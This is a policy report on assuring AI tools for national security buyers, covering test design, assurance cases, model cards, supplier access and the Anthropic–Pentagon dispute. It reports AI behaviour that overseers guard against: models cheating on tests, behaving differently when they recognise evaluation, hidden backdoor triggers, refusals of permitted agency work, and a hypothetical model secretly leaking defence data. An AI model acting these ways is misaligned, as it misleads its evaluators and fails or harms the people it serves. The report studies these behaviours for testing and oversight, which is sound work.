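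Rare failures are also easy to miss in an average. Rabanser and colleagues exclude breaches of safety constraints from their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. The triage agency should likewise report leaks separately from missed reports.

### Getting more from fewer trials

The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers can reach a verdict with considerably less testing by choosing their test material well and limiting what they claim.

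An enriched sample has a much higher proportion of relevant reports than ordinary traffic. Pooling, described in the previous section, produces such a sample by cutting a day's reading from 100,000 reports to 6,000. If the pools contain nearly all the relevant reports, the panel can collect 2,700 of them in about 810 analyst-shifts instead of 13,500. That would still take all ten analysts 81 days, but it is possible. Testers have to check the daily cap separately on ordinary traffic, because an enriched sample contains too few irrelevant reports.

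A random check for relevant reports outside the pool won't help much. If the panel reads 3,000 of the 94,000 discarded reports and finds nothing relevant, there could still be up to about 94 relevant reports among them, by the rule of three. The panel would learn more from planted reports and from reading extra reports that scored just below the tool's cut-off, where misses are most likely.

In a stratified design, testers divide the traffic into groups, sample each one separately, and weight the results by each group's share of ordinary traffic. Only five relevant reports a day are in Russian, so testers sampling at random would have to read about 1.2 million reports to find 59 of them. If 10,000 of each day's reports are in Russian, testers can sort by language first and read about 118,000 instead. They then get a separate result for Russian, but the reading still takes 590 analyst-shifts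 unless they also use pooling.

Prior evidence can reduce the number of new trials. Kaur calculates how strong new evidence must be from the odds before the test and how serious each kind of error is relative to the other. In the triage case, officials might think a tool is equally likely to be a bad one that catches 94% of relevant reports or a good one that catches 99%. If they also thought fielding the bad tool would be 100 times as bad as refusing the good one, they would need to see 89 catches without a miss. If earlier trials had already made the good tool four times as likely as the bad one, 63 would be enough. But somebody has to decide how much weight to give the earlier trials, and results from the supplier or from a previous version of the tool deserve less.

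When a failure is rare, testers can count a more common event that usually comes before it, such as crashes instead of deaths. They might count how often the tool tries to contact an outside server, including attempts that the firewall blocks. Kalra and Paddock also suggest simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and small pilot studies, though they expect some uncertainty to remain. With any of these methods, testers need to argue that the result applies to the failure that matters. A tool that rarely tries to contact outside servers might still leak a report in some other way.

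The agency can also make a narrower claim. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the practices don't support broad claims about how agentic systems behave, but could support narrower ones, such as claims about a bounded mission or a measured amount of run-to-run variation. Officials might first approve the triage tool only for English reports, which are easier to collect, and keep using the old keyword search for Russian ones.

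They could also keep the keyword search running as a backup for every language. If the tool catches 90% of relevant reports and the search finds half of the rest, together they would catch 95%. Testers can show that the tool alone reaches 90% with only 29 catches and no misses. But they also have to test the two together, because the search may miss the same reports as the tool.

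## How is the evidence put together into a case?

By this stage the triage agency has test results, network logs, legal advice and a folder of documents from the supplier. Before the responsible official can reach a decision, somebody has to show which results bear on which requirement, and why. In an assurance case, the *claims* state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the *evidence* is what people have observed about the system, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claims.

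Richard and colleagues describe what happens when a case lacks claims, evidence or an argument. Claims without evidence give people confidence that has no basis. Testing done without claims is unfocused, and it satisfies a process without helping anyone make a decision. If only the argument is missing, the case looks complete, but nobody has examined whether the results apply to the system in service.

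Most cases arrange their claims in a hierarchy. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing assurance cases automatically, describes a structure in which concrete evidence supports the lower claims, which then serve as evidence for the claims above them.

### A small case for the triage tool

The top claim should be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it name the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the triage tool, with invented details, it might read:

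> Version 4.1 of the tool, running on the agency's secret network with its cut-off at 0.6, meets the agency's requirements for forwarding text reports in English, Arabic and Russian, at volumes of up to 120,000 a day.

Four sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The tool forwards at least 95% of relevant reports | It caught 612 of 630 relevant reports from the agency's archive | The reports come from the last three months, and the score is high enough for 95% confidence |
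| It forwards no more than 2,000 reports a day | Ordinary code blocks every report after the 2,000th, and 59 days of replayed traffic never triggered the block | The code enforces the cap whatever the model does, and the replay shows that the block rarely costs the analysts a report |
| It sends no report contents outside the network | The firewall allows no outgoing connections, and a team of attackers failed to get data past it | The firewall works even if the model misbehaves |
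| It opens only reports that the agency's warrants cover | A filter removes all other reports first, and lawyers found no mistakes in 300 reports that it let through | The tool cannot open a report that it never receives |

A tool that caught exactly 95% of relevant reports would score 612 or better less than one time in 100. This calculation assumes that the tool's misses are independent, and the case should state that assumption. A fuller case would add a sub-claim about how many of the forwarded reports the analysts recognise as relevant.

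The case also has a gap, because only 32 of the 630 reports were in Russian. The tool caught all 32, but with so few reports the agency can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the tool catches at least about 91% of Russian reports. The agency could state this openly, keep running the old keyword search on Russian reports, and name the person who will collect more Russian reports.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for such a case, including tests of behaviour, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works inside. The triage case relies on tests, the lawyers' judgement and controls outside the model. It contains no evidence about why the model ranks one report above another, so it does little to help predict what the model will do with a new kind of report.

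### Sound results and a missing step

The first row of the table has a flaw that checking the numbers would not reveal. Suppose the agency's archive software tidies every report overnight, removing stray characters and standardizing the spelling of names. The testers used tidied reports, but in service the tool receives raw ones, with the same man's name spelled four ways. The tool caught 612 of the 630 archived reports, but it might catch only nine-tenths of them in raw form.

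The argument in that row covers the age of the reports and the size of the sample but not the form in which the tool received them. Once somebody notices this gap, it is easy to check, because the review panel has already marked these 630 reports. If the agency kept the raw versions, testers can run them through the tool without anyone reading them again. If the tool catches 573, or 91%, the sub-claim fails.

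Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and with particular measures. Each of these has to correspond to real use. In the triage case, the agency has to argue that it will install the version it tested, that live reports resemble the test reports, that the three months were typical, and that the panel's idea of relevance matches what the analysts need. For AI agents in particular, Richard and colleagues regard this kind of argument as the weak part of an assurance case.

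Developers of advanced models have had similar trouble. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. The tests measured the model's behaviour in specific tasks, but the claim was that it had no dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also found the top claim under-specified and wanted a better description of the model's deployment setting.

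*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining pieces of evidence that have different limits. For example, if the agency tested the tool's accuracy in three languages but its resistance to planted text only in English, it has shown both properties only for English reports.

### Model cards, system cards and structured arguments

Suppliers rarely deliver a case like the one above. They are more likely to send a model card or a system card. Powell and Oswald compared both kinds of card with structured arguments before designing a format for British security bodies.

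| Document | What a reader can see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose, training data, known limits and test results, in a short standard form | Faults and safeguards in the surrounding software, and whether a statement is a finding or an opinion |
| System card | How several models, other components and safeguards work together | Whatever the developer left out, because there is no fixed structure to show a gap |
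| Structured argument | Which evidence supports which claim | How the system compares with others, because each case has its own structure |

Researchers proposed model cards in 2018, and developers know them well. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ built a model card repository called Bailo, where each card goes through technical and policy reviews. Model cards are easy to fill in and compare, and the better ones break results down by group or condition. But one government interviewee told Powell and Oswald that people can still "just write down an opinion" on a card. Another worried about software that completes the cards automatically, because then nobody considers whether there is more to say.

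A system card covers more of what the agency will use than a model card does. A model card may omit the triage tool's safeguards altogether if they are in the analysts' screen or the firewall. Powell and Oswald's main example of a system card is OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4, a long, free-form document. They warn that readers, especially those with no technical background, can easily find its evidence convincing without noticing what is missing. They also found that system cards paid little attention to the law.

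Structured arguments put more pressure on suppliers to support their claims. They are usually drawn as flowcharts that break a broad goal, such as explainability, into smaller goals with evidence for each. A full chart for one broad goal can be very complex, so researchers have proposed argument patterns, which are partly completed charts that developers adapt to their own system. Even so, suppliers may not want to draw these charts, and buyers may have nobody who can read them.

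### The Turing Institute's framework

Powell and Oswald tried to combine the strengths of all three in a framework that draws on the same 28 interviews and industry workshop as their definition of assurance. It has two stages, each with two pillars. In the first stage, the agency and the supplier create the case, using a template and a companion guide to what counts as good evidence. In the second, the agency reviews the case. The review requires people with the right skills and clear responsibilities, as well as contract clauses (covered in the next section) that oblige the supplier to share evidence. If the agency has no relationship with the supplier, it has to gather all the evidence itself.

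The template is also a system card, but it has six fixed sections, unlike the free-form documents that developers publish. The last column applies these sections to the triage tool.

| Section | What goes in it | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Version, purpose, people responsible, main findings, review dates | A warning about Russian reports |
| Mission and legal compliance | Users, permitted and prohibited uses, effects on staff, alternatives without AI, legal basis | A comparison with the keyword search, and the limits in the warrants |
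| Supply chain | Who carried out each stage of development, and the origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models | The company behind the underlying language model |
| Performance and security | Test results, reasons for choosing each measure, attack tests, remaining security risks | Results at several cut-offs, by language |
| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | Whether names from one community raise a report's score |
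| Later review | Staff training, monitoring, error reports, dates for updates | Who checks a sample of the discarded reports |

The agency completes the section on mission and law without the supplier, but the supplier's help is useful for three of the other sections. The supply chain section can include reports from site visits and an assessment of whether the supplier's other customers pose a security risk. If the supplier will not say where its data came from, the agency fills in what it can and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

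Powell and Oswald separate law from ethics because they want agencies to treat legal compliance as the foundation and then go beyond it. They also separate the people who fill in the card from those who assess it. The ethics headings are provisional and come from GCHQ, because the security bodies had not yet agreed on a common set of principles.

The summary is for senior officials with little time, one of whom asked for "headline points" and the assurance that trusted experts had looked closely. It may use red, amber and green to mark areas of concern. The colours are convenient, but an official could not tell from an amber rating for performance that the problem was Russian reports, so the summary also needs a sentence stating the problem.

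The template's main weakness is that it gives suppliers little space to set out the argument. Powell and Oswald define an assurance case as evidence structured into a logical argument, but their template has one column for instructions and another for evidence. They ask for the reasons behind each performance measure and how the ethical evidence supports its goal. They also ask how the system copes with unfamiliar inputs, and the answer might expose the problem with the tidied reports. But a supplier could fill in every box without stating a top claim or explaining why archived reports can stand in for live ones. An agency using the template would benefit from attaching a one-page argument like the triage table.

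### One set of tests or a menu

Whoever writes the card still has to choose the evidence that goes into it. One option is a standard set of tests that every system must take. The agency can then compare products directly and spend its money on checking that a few tests are sound. This works well for properties with agreed measures, such as the share of relevant reports that a triage tool forwards.

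A standard set of tests works less well for fairness or explainability. Several of the people Powell and Oswald interviewed feared that it would favour whatever produces a score, and that teams would work through the list without considering whether the tests suited the system. One test could hardly assess the fairness of both a facial recognition system and a triage tool.

The other option is a menu of techniques, from which each project chooses according to the system's use and risks. The agency can then demand more for a targeting system than for office software, and accept sound evidence that a supplier already has in another form. The menu also suits work with outside suppliers because the agency may control only part of the system's development. If it receives a finished tool, it can attack the tool to find weaknesses. If it takes part in the design, it can require the developers to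 follow a security standard from the start.

The menus of techniques available in 2023 were long and general, and people in government and industry found them bewildering. Suppliers with a free choice can also pick the technique that makes their product look best. Powell and Oswald therefore propose a short menu that security bodies have approved in advance, with guidance on choosing from it and examples of completed cases. They cite the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit as a model.

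Under this compromise, the triage agency could make its test of relevant reports and its list of planted attacks compulsory for every candidate, and let each supplier choose among three approved ways of examining fairness. That balance seems right, but deciding which methods to approve is the hard part, and Powell and Oswald left it to future work. They also acknowledged that good tools for assessing AI security did not yet exist, so there would have been few security methods to approve.

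### Objections to assurance cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2013). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recalls that the work produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. He believes that such cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of actual safety.

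According to the inquiry's findings, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, one cause was that those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a formality. An agency that has already decided to buy an AI tool could easily treat its case the same way. Haddon-Cave also complained that many of the ministry's safety cases were long, obscure and poorly focused on major hazards. Defenders of the method can answer that these are faults of bad cases, and that a short case, written before the decision and starting from the worst things that could happen, would avoid them. This is reasonable but hard to prove. *Safety Cases*, a review of research on the method, says that the question of how to measure whether safety cases are effective and efficient still needs better answers.

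Suppliers may also fill a case with sales claims. Powell and Oswald insist on evidence and expect the agency to run its own tests because they accept that suppliers tend to promote their products instead of describing their limits. The reviewers of DeepMind's case used another remedy, a counter-case, which sets out the best argument that the top claim is false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this as a way to counter confirmation bias, which can affect honest authors too. For the triage tool, one reviewer might spend a week arguing that it will miss more than 5% of relevant reports in service, and would probably ask where the test reports came from.

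She would need the skills to ask, and few people have them. An industry expert told Powell and Oswald that ignorance within defence and security was the biggest limit on buying effective systems. They suggest training, and borrowing experts from other parts of government. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Turing Institute and Imperial College London, reports that the shortage remained two years later. *LLMs as Judges* explores the possibility that language models might do some of the reviewing. The models could plausibly spot a claim with no evidence. They would have more difficulty with the tidied reports, because the case includes nothing about the archive changing them.

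Much of the cost of writing a case is the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand, so the requirement favours large suppliers. Argument patterns and completed examples would reduce the work for small firms, and so would accepting evidence in whatever form a firm already has it. In the triage case, the agency also does the largest share of the work itself, because the supplier is not allowed to see the reports. Collecting 630 relevant reports by pooling takes about 190 analyst-shifts. Karner and colleagues suggest simpler worksheets, training and subsidies. None of these would remove the disadvantage completely, and for a low-risk use an agency may have to accept a less complete case from a small firm or pay to complete it.

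The last objection is that a finished case makes officials too confident. A case usually ends by stating that a system is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the decision-maker still has to ask how likely that statement is to be true. The paper applies a method called Assurance 2.0, which checks the logic of a case and then expresses belief in its top claim as a probability.

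Suppose the official is 95% sure of each of the four triage sub-claims. (This is her degree of belief, which is different from the 95% confidence level of a test.) If her doubts are independent, she can be only about 81% sure that all four are true:

> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The calculation also shows where more work would help. If she is only 80% sure that archived reports resemble live ones, a day spent comparing the two could raise her confidence much more than testing the tool on another thousand archived reports. The probabilities are still somebody's judgement, though, and a figure like 81% can create false confidence, so they are safer to use for finding the weakest step than for scoring the whole case.

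### Has anyone tried the framework?

In a summary for policymakers, *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) recommends that agencies and suppliers first try the card on particular systems, then invest in wider use. No results of such a trial appear to be public. The British government's collection of assurance techniques has an entry on Powell and Oswald's framework, which describes the method and its expected benefits. The entry also lists two limitations: the framework needs considerable expertise and staff time, and it depends on suppliers who may not want to share what they know.

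Karner and colleagues come closest to showing what happened next. They carried out 15 interviews with people in government and industry between August and October 2025. They repeat the 2024 definition of assurance but report no trial of the framework. They describe an organisation in the intelligence community that reviews its systems in-house and buys outside tools only for specialised tests. Security bodies there use model cards, standard sets of questions and ethics panels, and one interviewee found the documentation "incredibly helpful". Karner and colleagues also list internal system cards among current practices but do not say whether any follow the 2024 template. Agencies may have tried the framework in secret, but outsiders cannot learn from those trials.

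Practice elsewhere is less developed. Interviewees described AI assurance in the armed forces as "nascent", although the forces have long experience of testing equipment, and several thought outside help was critical. Police forces had the National Physical Laboratory test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory passed the work to a private company. Some officials regard assurance as box-ticking, or assume that any system they buy has already been assured.

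It is hard to choose an outside assurance firm because no certification scheme shows which ones are competent. Firms often cannot see the data or learn how an agency will use a system, and short contracts give them little reason to develop specialised services. The study puts the British assurance market's contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and cites a forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. That forecast covers the whole economy and is not evidence that defence buyers will get what they need.

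One interviewee wanted government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors to assess systems against them, and government to check the results. This would suit the triage agency, which could set the 95% threshold, let an outside firm examine the tool using invented reports, and run the test on real reports itself. Karner and colleagues note that practitioners may not trust the outside firm. With only 15 interviews, the study can't show how common this distrust is.

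There is a recent British example of a structured argument outside national security. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) sets out an assurance case for a digital twin, a computer model that uses AI to reproduce air traffic over the United Kingdom. The case was built on the TEA platform, an open-source tool for building cases as a team, with separate places for the context, the assumptions and the reasons behind each choice. Security bodies could run a small experiment with structured arguments. They could give one group of reviewers the triage evidence on a system card and another group the same evidence as a structured argument, leave the problem with the tidied reports in both, and count how many reviewers in each group find it.

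## What can a buyer learn about a system it did not build?

The triage agency could assemble its case because the tool ran on the agency's own network. The agency knew which version it had, could watch the tool's connections, and could feed it secret reports. Many buyers have less access. If the supplier's terms prevent an agency from checking a requirement, the agency has to rely on the supplier's claim, find its own safeguard, or buy something else.

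Evaluators with *black-box* access see only a model's inputs and outputs. With *white-box* access they can examine its inner workings, and *grey-box* access is anything in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt these terms. A buyer also has to consider documents and training records, which the terms do not obviously cover.

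| What the supplier provides | What the agency can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the supplier claims to meet each requirement, and for which version | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries through an interface | The share of relevant reports forwarded, the daily total, refusals | Which model answered, and how it behaves in untested conditions |
| Logs and reasoning records | Which files the tool opened and which connections it tried | Whether the records are complete and the reasoning is a true account |
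| The model's weights | That the model has not changed, and how it stands up to attacks that exploit its internals | What went into its training |
| Training data and process | Where the data came from, and what behaviour the supplier rewarded | Whether the records are complete |

A buyer may have what a lower row lists without having what the rows above it list. For example, an agency can download an open model's weights within hours but may never learn what data the developer used.

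### Documents

An agency can reject a tool on the basis of documents alone, but it can hardly accept one that way. If the supplier's description covers only English, the tool is unsuitable for a job that includes Arabic and Russian. The agency can also confirm a security certificate with the body that issued it. But a performance figure in a brochure is still the supplier's claim, and the supplier did not measure it on the agency's reports.

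The documents may also describe a different product from the one being bought. Anthropic sells a commercial version of its model Claude and a separate version for national security users, Claude Gov. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit covered below, describes some differences between them. The commercial version has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Claude Gov cannot act on the score, and Anthropic cannot see it. An official who had read only about the commercial version would expect protections that Claude Gov lacks.

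Gaps in the documents are harder to interpret. One government interviewee asked Powell and Oswald whether a supplier's failure to reveal the source of its training data should be a red flag. They think the answer depends on the use, the potential harm and the urgency. As with the pass mark, an agency should decide this before it reads the supplier's documents.

### Queries through an interface

With query access, the agency can run most of the tests in earlier sections. It can count how many relevant reports a tool forwards without knowing how the tool works. For tests with secret reports, though, the agency needs a copy of the tool on its own network.

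However many trials a tool passes, they are incomplete evidence. If a fault appears only under one condition, the overall failure rate is

> how often the condition occurs × how often the tool fails when it does

Trials put a limit on the product of the two only for the mix of reports tested. If no test report contains the phrase that triggers a backdoor, even ten million passed trials provide no evidence about how the system handles reports that contain it.

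Testers cannot find the phrase by trying every combination of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

The agency also cannot see which model is answering. The supplier can switch to a new version, or change the model's standing instructions and filters, without changing the name on the interface. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast the narrow military AI of earlier years, which stayed fixed, with generative models, which change constantly.

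The simplest way for an agency to learn that a tool has changed is for the supplier to tell it. If the supplier does not, the agency can keep a fixed set of a few hundred harmless reports and run them through the tool every morning. If the tool normally gives the same report the same relevance score, a shift in many scores suggests that something has changed, even if no report has crossed the cut-off. This check will miss a change that affects only material outside the set, such as a new kind of document. It also will not show what the supplier changed or whether the earlier test results still hold, which the next section discusses.

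### Logs and reasoning records

Logs can reveal breaches that do not show in the output. If the triage tool opens a file the warrants do not cover and then produces a normal-looking list, only a log of file access will reveal the breach. The agency should prefer logs from its own firewall and file servers, because a log written by the supplier's software is only as reliable as that software.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. An analyst who reads it may find that the tool forwarded the right report for a bad reason, such as the sender's surname. Suppliers sometimes withhold this text or provide only a summary, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. Even the full text may omit something that influenced the answer, so a buyer learns more from finding a bad reason in it than from finding none.

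Reasoning records are especially useful when a model can recognise a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Researchers usually detect it by reading the model's reasoning, so they may miss cases in which the model recognises a test but does not mention it there.

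A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and testers can check whether it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's reasoning mentions a test in 206 runs out of 1,000, and that the model breaks a rule in 1% of those runs and 4% of the others. The overall rate is 3.4%, but 4% is probably a better guide to behaviour in service. The rates might also differ because artificial scenarios are both easier to recognise and easier to handle. To separate the two explanations, testers can remove the details that gave the test away and rerun the scenarios.

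Models can also cheat on a test, for example by finding the answers or altering the scoring program. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each counting cheating differently. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a system's reported success rate. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. Its success rate is 60% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 75% if they exclude those tasks. An agency that wants the work done should count cheating as failure, but it needs logs to tell which of the 80 apparent successes are genuine.

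### The model's weights

An agency that holds a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of them. This short code in practice changes if any weight changes, so the agency can check each day that it is running the model it tested. If it also fingerprints the surrounding software and settings, the supplier cannot change the tool without the agency noticing.

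Access to the weights also makes testers' attacks more efficient. With only an interface, testers have to guess which phrases might make the tool discard a report. With the weights, they can calculate which small changes to a report would lower its score most, make those changes and repeat. They can also look for patterns of internal activity that come before bad outputs. These methods find faults that queries would miss, but no current method can show that a large model has no hidden trigger. The agency therefore still needs controls around the model to prevent acts that the model must never perform.

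### Training data and process

Some requirements concern how the supplier made the model, such as whether it obtained the training data lawfully or whether an opponent could have planted some of it. Tests of the finished model can provide some evidence on these points but cannot settle them. Testers with access to the training data can check whether their own test reports have leaked into it and measure how much Russian text it contains.

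Testers cannot read all of a system's training data. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. Searches find only what the testers think to look for, and that will not include an opponent's secret phrase.

The supplier may not have full records either. A company selling a triage tool might have adapted another company's model, which was trained on data collected by a third. Powell and Oswald heard that worries about copyright and intellectual property keep suppliers from being fully open about their data. They also note that each company in the chain may have tested its part against different threats, so good results for every part do not guarantee a good result for the whole system. The agency can ask for an evidence trail showing who supplied each dataset, but it will usually have to trust that the trail is complete.

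### When the supplier's rules differ from the buyer's

A model can behave exactly as its developer intended and still fail the buyer's requirement. Pistillo and Stix point out that intelligence gathering or offensive cyber work might conflict with a developer's written rules about protecting privacy and avoiding serious harm. In the worst case they imagine, a model that decides its user is breaking those rules secretly sends defence data to the press, or to company staff without security clearance.

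Refusals are more common. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the court order, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after learning of it.

A refusal could easily go unnoticed in the triage tool. Suppose the tool would otherwise recognise 96 of the 100 relevant reports, but the model refuses to process three of them because they describe how to build a bomb. If the surrounding software treats a missing answer as "not relevant", the tool forwards only 93 and fails the requirement. Testers who used only harmless invented reports would miss this failure.

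How easily the agency can find and change a supplier's rule depends on where the supplier puts it. The agency can read a rule in the contract and negotiate over it, and it can ask the supplier to switch off a filter in the software. A rule that the model learned in training may appear only when testers try the prompts that trigger it, and changing it can mean retraining the model. Because the supplier's rules are part of the deployed system, the agency should compare them with its own requirements before it signs the contract.

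### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Anthropic's usage rules reached two American courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military customers permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

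The company's chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough for weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

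The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" so that Anthropic could not jeopardise critical operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the company that its concerns were understandable but other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. In April, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, argued that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk).

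The Pentagon had a practical reason to worry that Claude might refuse requests. Kane and Chaudhry report that American commanders used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

When Anthropic would not give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. A California court struck down one designation on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The government had claimed that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, but it abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

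On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The statute at issue in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The appeals court majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. The dissenting judge thought the Washington statute also required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority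 Under FASCSA*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

For a buyer, it matters whether the two limits were in the contract or in the model. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that they were in both. According to the court order, which draws on sworn evidence that the government did not dispute, the usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used Claude. The order is better evidence about the policy than the Fortune report, but training can still make a model refuse.

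The appeals court counted the refusals the CDC received as evidence of a risk, while the California judge noted that nothing suggested malice. Both points are fair, since a refusal without malice still leaves the user without an answer. But the CDC was using the commercial version, so its experience is weak evidence about Claude Gov. A buyer that shares the Pentagon's worry can test the version it will use on a few thousand realistic military tasks and count the refusals. It would have to repeat the test for each new version, and the result would not settle who should decide what the military may do.

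Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is partly a warning about reliability, and buyers often complain that suppliers withhold such warnings. The Pentagon could take the warning seriously as evidence and still reject the limit as a contract term. The limit on surveillance depends mainly on a judgement about democratic values, which no test can settle. If a supplier's values conflict with an agency's lawful requirements, one of them has to change or the agency has to buy elsewhere. The California judge who found the designation illegal agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

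### Suppliers' reasons for secrecy

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some of what an assessor wants. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying, and a hostile state could also strip out its safeguards. RUSI says access arrangements have to guard against intellectual property theft, manipulation of models and their use as weapons by adversaries. A full description of a model's filters would help people evade them, and details about other customers may be confidential. Giving access to more officials, contractors and testers also increases the risk of a leak.

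These are strong reasons not to hand over weights or training data without safeguards, but they hardly apply to telling a customer that a model has changed, because a version number reveals almost nothing. An agency should expect to negotiate over access to weights but insist on notice of changes.

### Contract clauses

One lawyer told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king". Powell and Oswald suggest clauses that would entitle the agency to audits and spot-checks by its own staff or a third party, and to evidence of where datasets came from. The supplier would also have to report and fix faults, and save a copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred. Other clauses could require the supplier to disclose customers who raise security concerns, and limit its use of the agency's data to improve its product. The City of Amsterdam and the European Commission have published standard clauses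 that a British agency could adapt to English law.

A clause on changes, with invented details, might read:

> Every answer must carry the identifier of the version that produced it. The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its default settings, and must keep the old version available for 90 days after the change. It may install an urgent security fix at once if it tells the agency within 24 hours.

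The exception is necessary because a month's delay could leave a known weakness unfixed. The supplier has to pay to keep hardware running during the 90 days for an old version that few customers want, and it will pass the cost on.

Contracts should also cover the end of the relationship, because an agency is safer with a contractual promise of continued supply than with an offer made during a dispute. After the designation, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with engineers' support, until the military had moved to another product.

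A contract clause gives the supplier a duty, but someone still has to notice a breach, and a right to audit is of little use to an agency without auditors. Compensation also cannot undo the leak of a secret report. Powell and Oswald think warranties could sometimes make up for what a supplier will not disclose, but they concede that incomplete knowledge may not be good enough in national security.

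### Access for people

Powell and Oswald suggest that a supplier could let auditors inspect its intellectual property through escrow, in which a neutral party holds the material and gives access on agreed terms. RUSI bases its security controls on least privilege (testers get only the access their task requires), data minimisation and time limits. For the triage tool, two testers might spend two weeks at a locked machine that holds both the weights and the agency's marked reports. They could run any attack but copy nothing, and the agency would wipe the machine afterwards.

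This protects both sides' secrets, but it requires hardware, supervision and skilled people. Because of the time limit, testers may also be unable to follow up on an odd result they notice while writing their report.

Cleared supplier staff can look at the reports the tool missed and explain the failures, and they may be the only people able to do so. But clearance is slow, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

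One interviewee recommended "old-fashioned" site visits, which are much quicker to arrange. Visitors can find out who can alter the training data and ask to see the record of the last change. They will learn little about how the model behaves, and a supplier with notice of the visit can make its practices look better than they usually are.

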